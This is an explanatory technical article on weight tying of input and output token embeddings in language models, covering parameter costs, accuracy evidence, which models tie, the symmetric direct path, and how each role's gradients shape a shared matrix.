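# Tied and untied token embeddings in language models, and what they mean for reading output features

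## The two token matrices of a language model and what it means to share them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks, and sometimes single bytes. Because the network computes with vectors, it uses a matrix called the input embedding to turn each token into a vector. Another matrix, the unembedding (or output embedding), turns the network's final vector into a score for every token. Both matrices have one row per token, and the rows are usually the same length, so designers can use a single matrix for both jobs, which engineers call weight tying. A model with one shared matrix is tied, and a model with two separately trained matrices is untied.

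Sharing the two matrices or keeping them separate affects a model's size and, slightly, its accuracy. It also matters to people who study how these models work internally, because they often name an internal vector after the tokens that the unembedding matches to it.

### One token's route through the model

In a model with a vocabulary of V tokens, numbered from 1 to V, and vectors of d numbers each, the input embedding W_E is a matrix with V rows and d columns. When token i appears in the text, the model only copies row i, written e_i, though some models also rescale the row or add a vector for the token's position.

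The row e_i is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer computes a new vector from the stream, drawing also on earlier positions in the text, and adds the result to it. If Δ_1 to Δ_L stand for what the L layers add, the stream ends up as

h = e_i + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L

A final normalisation step then brings h to a standard scale. The unembedding, W_U, has one row u_j for each token j, and the dot product of that row with the normalised vector is the token's logit, its raw score:

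z_j = u_j · norm(h)

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over the vocabulary, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the normalised final vector is (2, 1). The dot products are 2, 1 and −2, and the softmax converts them to probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. The first token is the most likely because its row is closest in direction to the final vector.

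Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A logit also depends on length. Stretching the first row to (2, 0) doubles that token's logit to 4 but leaves the row's cosine similarity with the final vector at 0.89.

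In a tied model, u_j = e_j for every token. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *onóna*, write the whole tied model with a single table E. The input is a row of E, the logits are E multiplied by the final vector, and a softmax follows. Other papers give the unembedding one column per token instead of one row, so they write the same arrangement as W_U = W_Eᵀ. Any training step that changes a token's row changes both the token's input vector and the score it receives as a candidate for the next position.

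### Features and the logit lens

Researchers look for individually meaningful directions in the residual stream, which they call features. A feature's activation is how strongly it is present at a given position. Researchers can study what causes a feature to activate or what effects it has.

An input feature is a direction whose activation indicates something about the text so far, such as that the current token is a French word. An output feature is a direction whose activation raises or lowers the probability of particular next tokens, such as "York". A direction can be both. For example, a direction that is active inside an open bracket indicates that the bracket is still open, and it may well also raise the probability of a closing bracket.

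The most common way to name a direction is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced on the forum LessWrong in 2020. The method treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final vector. It applies the final normalisation, multiplies by W_U and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Applying it at each layer shows how the prediction develops. The method's main assumption, which Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, is that intermediate vectors use the same coordinates as final ones. This is often false. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, relaxes the assumption by first passing the vector through a trained affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), with a separate map for each layer.

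The same multiplication works on a single direction. Suppose a layer adds a direction v to the stream with strength a. Leaving normalisation aside, and leaving aside whatever later layers do with v, the logit of token j changes by

a × (u_j · v)

Sorting the vocabulary by u_j · v in descending order therefore puts the tokens that the direction favours most first. If the top tokens are "Monday", "Friday" and "Tuesday", a researcher will probably label the direction "days of the week".

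W_U has become the usual dictionary for naming directions because it is already part of the model, needs no further training, and its entries are readable strings. It also has a definite meaning at the last layer, where the model itself multiplies by W_U. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, presents the logit lens first and the tuned lens second in its chapter on intermediate representations.

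However, this is a dictionary of outputs, so a name taken from it can mislead a researcher about what a direction records. In an untied model, the researcher can also compare v with W_E and get a separate list of matching tokens. In a tied model, both comparisons use the same rows, so a strong match with "Monday" is equally consistent with a direction that marks "Monday" in the text and one that predicts it.

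### Why designers tie

The first reason is size. Each matrix has V × d entries regardless of how many layers the model has, so the two matrices make up a larger share of the parameters in small models. Pythia, a suite of research models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, is untied at every size and shows this pattern. The figures below come from the parameter tables of Lopardo and colleagues.

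| Model | Parameters, untied | Parameters if tied | Share of both matrices in the untied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70.4M | 44.7M | 73.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 162.3M | 123.7M | 48.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 405.3M | 353.8M | 25.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,011.8M | 908.8M | 20.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,775.2M | 2,646.4M | 9.2% |

Tying removes one of the two matrices, so it saves about half of the share in the last column. This saving is over a third of the smallest model and under 5% of the largest.

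Vocabularies, however, have grown since Pythia, which strengthens the case for sharing the matrices. Pythia-2.8B has vectors of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so each matrix has about 129 million entries. Google's Gemma 3 4B has vectors of the same length but 262,208 rows. Its output matrix holds 671 million weights, or 16.8% of the model's nominal parameters, according to *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). A second matrix would add another 671 million weights, a large increase for a model of that size.

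An untied model's extra table takes up more memory during training than its parameter count suggests. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, estimates that a common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory for each trainable parameter, including the optimiser's running averages. At that rate, a table of 537 million parameters, Shravan's figure for a vocabulary of 130,000 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, takes up more than 8 gigabytes. Untying hardly changes computing time, since an untied model does the same lookup and the same final multiplication as a tied one. In a test by Luo and colleagues, a tied model trained at 614,000 tokens per second and its untied twin at 616,000.

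The second reason is accuracy. The classic evidence comes from *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016). Press and Wolf argued that a network should react similarly to synonyms, so their input rows should be similar, and that it should give similar scores to interchangeable words, so their output rows should be similar too. Earlier work, such as Mnih and Hinton (2009), had tied the matrices without testing the effect, and Inan and colleagues developed their own justification at the same time as Press and Wolf.

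Press and Wolf worked with recurrent networks, the standard design before the transformer. They measured perplexity, where a score of 78 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a random choice among 78 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, tying lowered a large recurrent model's perplexity on held-out text from 78.4 to 74.3 and its parameter count from 66 to 51 million. For the recurrent highway network, a more advanced design, tying lowered perplexity from 68.5 to 66.0 and the parameter count from 32 to 24 million.

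Results for Press and Wolf's small model were more mixed. Tying alone lowered its perplexity from 114.5 to 112.4 on the Penn Treebank, from 195.3 to 187.1 on a Wikipedia sample called text8 and from 110.8 to 106.8 on BBC news, but raised it slightly on film reviews, from 94.3 to 94.8. The gains were larger when they also inserted a small regularised matrix just before the output, so that the shared rows did not have to serve as both input and output embeddings without adjustment. With that addition, perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell to 100.9.

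In translation models, tying mostly saved space. It shrank an English–French system from 168 to 122 million parameters and barely changed its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations (from 33.13 to 33.26). Sharing a third matrix, the one for the source language, reduced the system to 80 million parameters, with a BLEU score of 33.46.

On the Penn Treebank, tying worsened the large model's perplexity on its own training text from 37.8 to 48.5, but improved its performance on new text. Press and Wolf interpreted this as reduced overfitting, because a model with fewer parameters memorises less. This helps on a small corpus that the model passes over many times, but it ought to matter much less for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

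In recent small-scale tests, tied models still did slightly better than untied ones. Luo and colleagues trained transformers with tied and untied matrices on equal amounts of text. Untying raised the loss by 0.009 nats at 142 million parameters and by 0.003 at 330 million (0.01 nats corresponds to about 1% in perplexity). These differences are too small to establish that tying is better, since two tied runs at the smaller size differed by 0.008 when only the random seed changed. It is safer to conclude that the untied model gained nothing from almost 39 million additional parameters. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) also reports that tied models did better than untied ones at every vocabulary setting, by roughly 1%, with 42% fewer parameters. Those models were also small and far from fully trained.

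There is also contrary evidence from transformers. Chung and colleagues found in 2020 that separating the matrices improved average results on XTREME, a set of multilingual tasks. Lopardo and colleagues think tying becomes less worthwhile as models grow, because it saves a smaller share of the parameters while the drawback of making one matrix meet two different demands remains. They recommend untying wherever the parameter budget allows it.

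### Which models tie

Developers have largely followed that logic. Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties the embeddings in its 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models but not in those of 8B and above. Meta's Llama 3 generation switches from tied to untied at a similar size. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's fully open models, are untied at all sizes, including a 1B model for which tying would have saved many parameters.

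Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the widest count, in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They examined the files of 291 open model repositories and found 101 tied and 190 untied. The ratio is only a rough guide to practice because of how they chose the repositories. They started from the 500 most-downloaded text-generation repositories in October 2026, which include many retrained copies of the same few models. They then left out repositories with an embedding file above 3 gigabytes, which removed some of the largest. Their list of individual models is more useful than the totals, and most of the following table comes from it.

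| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | all sizes | none |
| Pythia | none | all sizes |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 8B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and above |
| SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | 135M to 3B | none |
| Granite 4.0-H | all sizes | none |
| Gemma 2, 3 and 4 | all sizes checked, up to 31B | none |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | none | all sizes |
| gpt-oss | none | 20B, 120B |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | none | all |
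| GLM-5 to GLM-5.3 | none | all |
| Kimi-K2, MiniMax-M3, MiMo-V2.5 | none | all |

Among the leading open models of 2026, most of the very large ones have untied embeddings. Qwen3.5's documentation suggests that it follows the same pattern as its predecessor. Qwen's model card for the 4B model describes the output layer as tied to the token embedding, while the card for the 397B model has no such note.

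Gemma is the large exception. Facebook Research documents tied embeddings in all four Gemma 4 models that its software supports, from the smallest to the 31B. The published sizes are consistent with this. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the E4B model 670 million parameters for its main token embedding, which is the size of one matrix with 262,144 rows and 2,560 columns; two would need twice that. The figure for the 31B model is 1,410 million, so tying saves well over a billion parameters. On Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 in June 2026. The top open model, GLM 5.1, which is untied and has 744 billion parameters, scored 1475. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of tying, but it does show that a model of this size can be strong with tied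 embeddings.

A model's name or size doesn't reliably indicate whether its embeddings are tied. The 1.5B models of the Qwen2.5 family are tied, but Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek built from one of them, as untied. They checked the "tie_word_embeddings" setting in each model's configuration file and, where it was missing, looked for a separately stored output matrix. Anyone can make the same check in a minute before interpreting a model's features.

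## What sharing does to the direct path from input to prediction

Part of every prediction comes straight from the input embedding. The residual stream ends as h = e_i + Δ_1 + … + Δ_L, so its dot product with u_j splits into separate terms (leaving the final normalisation aside for now):

u_j · h = e_i · u_j + u_j · Δ_1 + … + u_j · Δ_L

The direct path takes the row e_i to the unembedding without any layer changing it, and gives token j a score of e_i · u_j after token i. In a tied model u_j = e_j, so the score becomes e_i · e_j.

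*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains the role of this term using a model with no layers. Such a model predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, or how often each token follows another. Its loss is lowest when e_i · u_j equals the logarithm of the probability that j follows i, up to a constant for each i that the softmax cancels.

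The same term appears in a model of any depth and depends only on the current token. Other parts of a full model also learn some bigram statistics, so the direct path tends to supply the pairs that general grammar rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues add that we should not expect W_U to reverse W_E, despite the name "unembedding", because the model has to predict the next token, not the current one.

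### Why tied tokens predict themselves

The direct path's scores form a table S, with a row for each current token and a column for each candidate next token. For an untied model, S = W_E W_Uᵀ, and for a tied one, S = W_E W_Eᵀ. The tied table is symmetric because e_i · e_j = e_j · e_i, so the direct path gives "York" after "New" the same score as "New" after "York".

The tied table is also positive semi-definite, which means that for any numbers c_1 to c_V, the sum of c_i c_j S_ij over all pairs is never negative. It can't be, because it equals the squared length of the vector c_1 e_1 + … + c_V e_V. Setting c_i = 1, c_j = −1 and the rest to zero gives

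S_ii + S_jj ≥ 2 S_ij

so two tokens can never both score each other above themselves. If all the vectors have the same length r, the result is stronger. Then e_i · e_j is r² times the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and this is largest when a token meets its own vector. Every token's top prediction is itself.

For example, take New = (1, 0), York = (0.8, 0.6) and city = (0, 1), which all have length 1.

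| Current token | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Score for "city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| York | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| city | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the input is "New", the direct path ranks "York" second, behind "New" itself, but only because their vectors are similar. For the same reason, it ranks "New" second when the input is "York". If the vectors differ in length, a neighbour with a longer vector can score higher than the input token, although the token with the longest vector still predicts itself.

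### Why symmetric scores cannot represent word order

In real text, "York" often follows "New", but "New" seldom follows "York". *Why not tie embeddings?*, an online essay, uses similar pairs, such as "William Shakespeare" and "Saudi Arabia", to argue against tying.

A tied model without layers can't represent such an order. It computes the probability of j after i as exp(S_ij) divided by Z_i, the total for row i. Since S_ij = S_ji,

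Z_i × P(j after i) = Z_j × P(i after j)

This condition defines a reversible chain, a random process that has the same statistics forwards and backwards. If the model generated a long text by sampling one token after another, "York New" would appear as often as "New York".

An untied model avoids this because its output rows are separate from its input rows. Suppose the input rows are New = (1, 0) and York = (0, 1), and the output rows are York = (2, 0), city = (0, 2) and New = (−1, −1).

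| Current token | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Score for "city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| York | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The softmax now gives "York" about 84% of the probability after "New", and "city" the same share after "York".

Untied models are also limited, because the table W_E W_Uᵀ has rank at most d, so every row is a combination of at most d basic rows. A full table of bigram statistics for 50,000 tokens could need many more than the few thousand that d allows. The usual way to find the closest table of rank d is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components of decreasing size. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes keeping the largest components and setting the rest to zero. Adding layers does not remove the limit. Luo and colleagues note that the log-probabilities of a model with a single softmax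 have rank at most d + 1 across all contexts.

A tied table has the same cap on rank and can represent less within it. Any table is the sum of a symmetric part, which holds the average of the scores for a pair of tokens in its two orders, such as "New York" and "York New", and an antisymmetric part, which holds half the difference between those scores and therefore all the information about order. The closest tied table by least squares can match only the positive components of the symmetric part, so it loses the information about order.

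Press and Wolf tested tying in word2vec's skip-gram model, which has no layers between the two matrices. The model learns word vectors by predicting nearby words on either side, so word order hardly matters to it, but each word's score with itself, e_i · e_i, still does. Words seldom occur next to themselves, so training has to keep this score low, which it can do only by shrinking the vector. Goldberg and Levy made this argument in 2014, and Press and Wolf's results fit it. On the MEN benchmark, which compares vector similarities with human judgements of how related words are, the correlation was 0.66 for untied input vectors, 0.61 for untied output vectors and 0.50 for tied vectors. On a benchmark of verbs, it was 0.41, 0.34 and 0.12.

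### What the final normalisation changes

GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a trained gain and adds a trained bias vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step except the division is fixed after training, so researchers can fold the fixed steps into the neighbouring matrix.

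The division multiplies all of the direct path's scores at a position by the same number, so it changes how much the path contributes to the prediction but not which token the path gives the highest score. The model computes the divisor from the whole final vector, so if the layers make that vector ten times as long as e_i, the direct path's scores are about a tenth of what they would be with e_i alone.

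The bias adds a fixed amount to each candidate's score. This lets a tied model favour common tokens, but it carries no information about order because it is the same after every current token.

Unequal gains matter more. Many recent models omit the subtraction step. With gains g_1 to g_d, their tied score before the division is

g_1 e_i1 e_j1 + g_2 e_i2 e_j2 + … + g_d e_id e_jd

The score between two tokens is still the same in both directions, but a token no longer has to score highest after itself. In the tied example, with gains of 4 and 1, "New" scores 3.2 after "York", while "York" scores 2.92. In models that subtract the average, unequal gains also make the symmetry inexact.

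The normalisation can also mislead people who inspect a tied model's weights. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) loads GPT-2 models with a popular library that centres the unembedding and folds the normalisation weights into the matrices next to them. Only the unembedding has a normalisation just before it, so this processing changes the embedding and unembedding differently, and the two no longer match in a tied model.

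### How layers restore the order

A tied model with layers can correct the direct path. Suppose one layer adds a linear function of the stream, so that the row vector e_i becomes e_i + e_i M for some matrix M. The score for token j is then

e_i · (I + M) e_j

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. M need not be symmetric, so the scores need not be either.

In the tied example, it is enough for the layer to add to each vector a copy of itself turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The matrix for this rotation has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Adding the rotated copy changes New from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and York from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.2, 1.4), but leaves the rows that score the candidates unchanged.

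| Current token | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Score for "city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| York | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| city | −1 | −0.2 | 1 |

"New" now predicts "York", and "York" predicts "city". The layer has raised the score from "New" to "York" from 0.8 to 1.4 and lowered the score from "York" to "New" from 0.8 to 0.2. Each token's score for itself is still 1, so "city" still predicts itself. A layer could also lower these self-scores by subtracting some of e_i from the stream.

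This correction adds far fewer parameters than untying. For vectors of 2,560 numbers, M has about 6.6 million entries, roughly a twentieth as many as a separate unembedding with 50,000 rows. It is also less flexible, because it is equivalent to an unembedding with rows (I + M) e_j, where the same transformation has to produce every row from the matching input row.

Press and Wolf inserted a small regularised matrix, P, before the output, and it plays a related role. Their tied model gives token j the score e_j · P h₂, where h₂ is the vector from the last recurrent layer. If h₂ were e_i, P would play the same role as the transpose of I + M. In their networks h₂ is never e_i, because the recurrent layers replace the vector instead of adding to it, so there is no direct path to correct. P has the broader role of converting h₂ into the coordinates of the shared rows.

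P helped mainly when the matrices were tied. On the Penn Treebank, it added about 40,000 parameters to the small models and lowered perplexity by 11.5 points in the tied model but only 2.8 in the untied one. On text8, it lowered the tied model's perplexity by 3.9 points and raised the untied model's by 3.7. Some of the gain may come from the training penalty on large values in P. P did not help the large models, which already used dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off units during training.

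A layer that could make the correction may still fail to learn it. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, studied a one-layer transformer on sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the previous one. A 0 changes to a 1 with probability p, and a 1 changes to a 0 with probability q. They prove that when p + q is greater than 1, so that symbols tend to switch, the tied model has a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a better setting exists. There, the model ignores its input and gives each symbol a probability equal to its overall frequency.

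With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the tied model ended up at this point. It predicted a 1 with a probability of about 0.38 every time, when the correct probability was 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. The untied model learned the correct probabilities. Makkuva and colleagues prove that the same point is a saddle when the weights are untied, so some small changes to the weights reduce the loss.

The direct path probably explains why the threshold is at p + q = 1. In this model, a single vector e represents the difference between the two symbols, and the tied direct path scores a 1 higher by e · e after a 1 than after a 0. Since e · e can't be negative, the path alone can represent only sequences in which a 1 is at least as likely after a 1 as after a 0, that is, those with p + q ≤ 1. In experiments with two or more layers, the loss stalled for a while at the bad value and then fell to the best possible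 one. Large language models have many layers, so they are unlikely to get stuck this way.

### Does GPT-2's first MLP act as a second embedding?

In GPT-2 Small, which is tied, the first layer seems to do much of the correcting. Each transformer layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The first MLP can therefore convert a token's input row into a very different vector before the later layers use it.

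McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tested this directly by subtracting the input embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. This cut the direct path and left later layers with only what the first layer had written. Average loss on 3,000 documents of web text fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the model did marginally better without the input embedding in later layers, although the first layer still needed it. For their own analysis, they replaced W_E with an "effective embedding", computed by passing each token through the first MLP with attention switched off.

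This is good evidence that the first MLP works as an extra embedding step in GPT-2 Small, but weaker evidence that tying is the cause. Showing that would require running the same test on a matching untied model.

McDougall and colleagues also consider whether later layers suppress the self-scores. They mainly study an attention head that lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text and that the model is about to predict again. One of their three theories for why such heads form is that a tied direct path tends to predict a copy of the current token, and the heads counteract this. The strongest examples they found were in tied models, but weaker ones also appear in Pythia, which is untied. The head mostly does not suppress function words such as "of", which have shorter vectors and so lower self-scores. This pattern fits the theory, but McDougall and colleagues note that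 it fits the other two theories as well.

Work on untied models suggests that the first MLP's role has a more general cause than sharing. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) looked for small sets of weights in GPT-2 and Pythia that still predict bigrams when all other weights except the embeddings and normalisation are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough whatever the model's size, and the first MLP held the largest share. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights gave per-token losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram model. Removing these small sets did about as much damage as removing weights chosen for their overall importance, while removing random sets of the same size did almost none.

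Chang and Bergen also measured how far each layer's vectors would have to rotate to match the input vectors or the final vectors. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the input vectors from 0 to 56 degrees and reduced the median rotation to the final vectors from 71 to 46 degrees. The first layer of Pythia-160M also turned the vectors sharply towards the final ones.

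An untied model like Pythia could store much of its bigram table in the direct path, but its first MLP still does much of the bigram prediction. One likely reason is that the layers also use an untied input row as a description of the current token, so training can't shape it for bigram prediction alone. The architecture may also contribute, because Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in the first MLP when they ran their search on a model with random weights.

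## Which role trains the shared matrix

Training adjusts the rows of both matrices over many steps. At each step, it computes a gradient for each row, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest, and moves the row a short way in the opposite direction. In a tied model, a row can have two gradients, one from its use as an input and one from its use as a candidate for the next token. The training software adds them, so the role with the larger and more consistent gradients mostly determines the values in the shared matrix.

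### How each role changes a row

Consider a single prediction, where the current token is i and the correct next token is c. In this section, h stands for the final vector after normalisation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to c:

L = −log p_c = log(exp z_1 + … + exp z_V) − z_c

If the logit z_j rises slightly, the loss changes by p_j times the rise, or by p_c − 1 times the rise when j is the correct token. Since z_j = u_j · h, the output role has these gradients:

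(p_c − 1) h for the row of the correct token

p_j h for the row of every other token j

A training step therefore moves the correct token's row towards h and every other row away from h. The softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every row moves at every step.

For the input role, the error first has to travel back to the start of the model. At the final vector, the gradient is

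g = p_1 u_1 + … + p_V u_V − u_c

The gradient of the loss with respect to h, written g, is the average of the output rows, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the row of the correct token. The gradient for the input row e_i is Jᵀg, where J is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to e_i. Every other input row has a gradient of zero because the model didn't use it.

Press and Wolf derived these rules for recurrent networks, considering one prediction at a time. In a transformer, a token's input row also affects later predictions through attention, so its gradient includes a contribution from each of them. Lagzian, Halvachi and colleagues (2026) derive this more general version in *AF-Muon*, a paper on an optimiser for tied models. In both cases, only tokens present in the text receive an input gradient.

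At each training step in a tied model, every row except the current token's gets exactly the output update. The current token's row gets the input gradient plus p_i h. The second term is usually small because words seldom appear twice in a row, and Press and Wolf confirmed that their networks gave such repeats a low probability. That row's update therefore comes mostly from the input gradient. Press and Wolf concluded that a tied matrix should develop much like an untied output matrix, and their comparison of the trained matrices supported this.

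### One step in numbers

The previous section's tied example with the rotating layer shows how the two updates combine. The shared matrix has the rows New = (1, 0), York = (0.8, 0.6) and city = (0, 1). After "New", the final vector is (1, 1), so the logits for "New", "York" and "city" are 1, 1.4 and 1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.286, 0.427 and 0.286.

Suppose the correct next token is "York". The output role moves York's row by 0.573 times (1, 1) and each of the other two rows by −0.286 times (1, 1). For the input role, subtracting York's row from the average output row, (0.63, 0.54), leaves (−0.17, −0.06). Passing this back through the layer gives New's row a gradient of (−0.23, 0.11), so the row moves in the opposite direction, by (0.23, −0.11). The table shows the movements before training multiplies them by the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

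| Row | Movement from the output role | Movement from the input role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | (−0.29, −0.29) | (0.23, −0.11) | (−0.06, −0.40) |
| York | (0.57, 0.57) | (0, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| city | (−0.29, −0.29) | (0, 0) | (−0.29, −0.29) |

Flattened into a vector of six numbers, the total has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the output part and 0.13 with the input part. The example is unrealistic in that, with only three tokens, "New" gets a 29% chance of following itself, so the output role has a large effect on its row. With a realistic vocabulary, that chance would be close to zero, and almost all of the change to New's row would come from the input role.

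### Why counting rows is not enough

The output role updates every row, but most of the updates are tiny. The correct token's row moves by (1 − p_c) times h, and the other rows move in the opposite direction by the same total amount. Early in training, a model with 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of around 1 in 50,000, so the correct token's row moves by almost all of h and each other row by about a fifty-thousandth of it. The large output updates, like the input updates, therefore go mainly to tokens that occur in the text.

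Modern training also processes far more text per step than Press and Wolf considered in their derivation. In a small GPT-style model that Lagzian and colleagues trained with 524,288 tokens per step, 60% of the rows received gradients from the input role at each step. Pythia's steps are four times as large, at 2,097,152 tokens according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), so the share is probably larger for a vocabulary of similar size. Since most rows receive gradients from both the input and output roles, the balance depends on how large each role's gradients are.

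### How large the two gradients are

Lopardo and colleagues measured this in OLMo-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model with tied and untied versions. They trained the tied version from scratch with its standard settings and recorded the length of each role's gradient at each of the first 1,000 steps, without altering the training. The output gradient was longer throughout and made up about 70% of the sum of the two lengths.

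The effect of this split on the actual update depends on the angle between the two gradients. In Lagzian and colleagues' model, the gradients were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.003. If that were also true of OLMo-1B, a 70:30 split would give the summed gradient a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the output gradient and 0.39 with the input gradient. The sum would point mostly in the output gradient's direction, with a noticeable contribution from the input gradient.

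Near-perpendicular gradients also mean that a small step for one role barely changes the loss through the other. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the two roles don't conflict, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Small conflicts could also build up over many steps.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the output matrix's direct connection to the loss. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes a mechanism that may also contribute. The error in the logits has one entry per token in the vocabulary, but the final vector has only d entries, so only part of the error can pass back through the unembedding to the layers and the input embedding. Godey and Artzi found that 95% to 99% of the logit gradient's length lay in directions that cannot pass back in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3,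 OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models.

The output matrix does learn from those directions, because its update uses the whole error. In a small byte-level model, Murugan (2026, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*) removed the blocked part of the error from the output matrix's update but left the signal to the layers intact. This raised the average loss over three runs from 2.26 to 2.89. Murugan disputes Godey and Artzi's claim that the blockage harms training, but both accounts imply that the output role learns from errors that never reach the input role. Neither predicts a 70:30 split, because the length of the input gradient also depends on the lengths of the output rows and on how much the layers amplify the signal passing back through them.

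That amplification can be large. *GLM-130B* (2022), which describes a bilingual model with 130 billion parameters, reports that the embedding layer's gradient was often orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers early in training. Shrinking the embedding gradient to a tenth stabilised training. *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability* (2024) also argues that the token embedding gets the largest gradient in models that normalise the stream before each layer. In contrast, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) attributes the dominant share of the total gradient to the output layer. These works mostly compare the embedding or the output layer with the rest of the network, so they neither confirm nor refute the 70% figure. But they make it risky to assume that the same split holds for other designs, or for OLMo-1B after its first 2 billion tokens.

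### How far each matrix moves when they are separate

Lopardo and colleagues also examined checkpoints of untied models, where each matrix receives only its own gradients. They compared each token's row with the same row at the start of training and averaged the cosine similarities.

| Untied model | Point in training | Output matrix | Input matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | step 20,000 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
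| OLMo-7B | step 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-1B | first checkpoint after the start | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Pythia-1B | end of training | 0.21 | 0.32 |

In all three models, the output matrix changed direction more than the input matrix, and most of the difference arose early in training. During OLMo-7B's first 10,000 steps, the similarity between consecutive checkpoints fell to about 0.78 for the output matrix but stayed above 0.96 for the input matrix. In Pythia-1B, the two matrices changed at similar rates after about step 4,000. By the end of training, Pythia's input matrix had also lost most of its original direction, so training in the input role also changes a matrix substantially, given enough time.

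The lengths of OLMo-1B's input rows had also changed little after 10,000 steps. Most were still between 0.8 and 1.0, close to their starting values.

These figures are hard to treat as further evidence that output gradients are larger, because OLMo, like most large models, trains with AdamW. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so multiplying all of one matrix's gradients by ten would leave its steps almost unchanged. The input matrix may instead turn more slowly because rare tokens' rows have no gradient at most steps, or because its gradients vary more between batches and partly cancel out. The rows' starting lengths also matter, because a short row turns further than a long one when both move by the same amount.

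In a tied matrix, AdamW applies a single divisor to the sum of the input and output gradients. The update therefore preserves the ratio between them, so the measurement on tied OLMo-1B is more relevant to the shared matrix than the drift figures are.

### Changing the balance

To test whether the imbalance shapes the shared matrix, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradient by a constant before adding it to the output gradient. They trained tied OLMo-1B from scratch twice, once with a factor of 5 and once without scaling, for 10,000 steps (20 billion tokens) each. They compared each shared matrix with the separate input and output matrices of untied OLMo-1B at the same step. Separate training runs use unrelated coordinates, so the researchers aligned the matrices before averaging the cosine similarity between matching rows. They also tried factors of 2 and 10 in shorter runs, compared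 after 1,000 steps.

| Step | Input gradient | Similarity to untied input matrix | Similarity to untied output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | unscaled | 0.172 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | × 2 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | × 10 | 0.173 | 0.190 |
| 10,000 | unscaled | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| 10,000 | × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

At step 10,000, the shared matrix became slightly more like the untied input matrix and slightly less like the untied output matrix. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the balance of gradients determines which role dominates. Their experiment can test a causal claim because it changes that balance directly and keeps the model and training recipe the same, but the results support a weaker conclusion than theirs.

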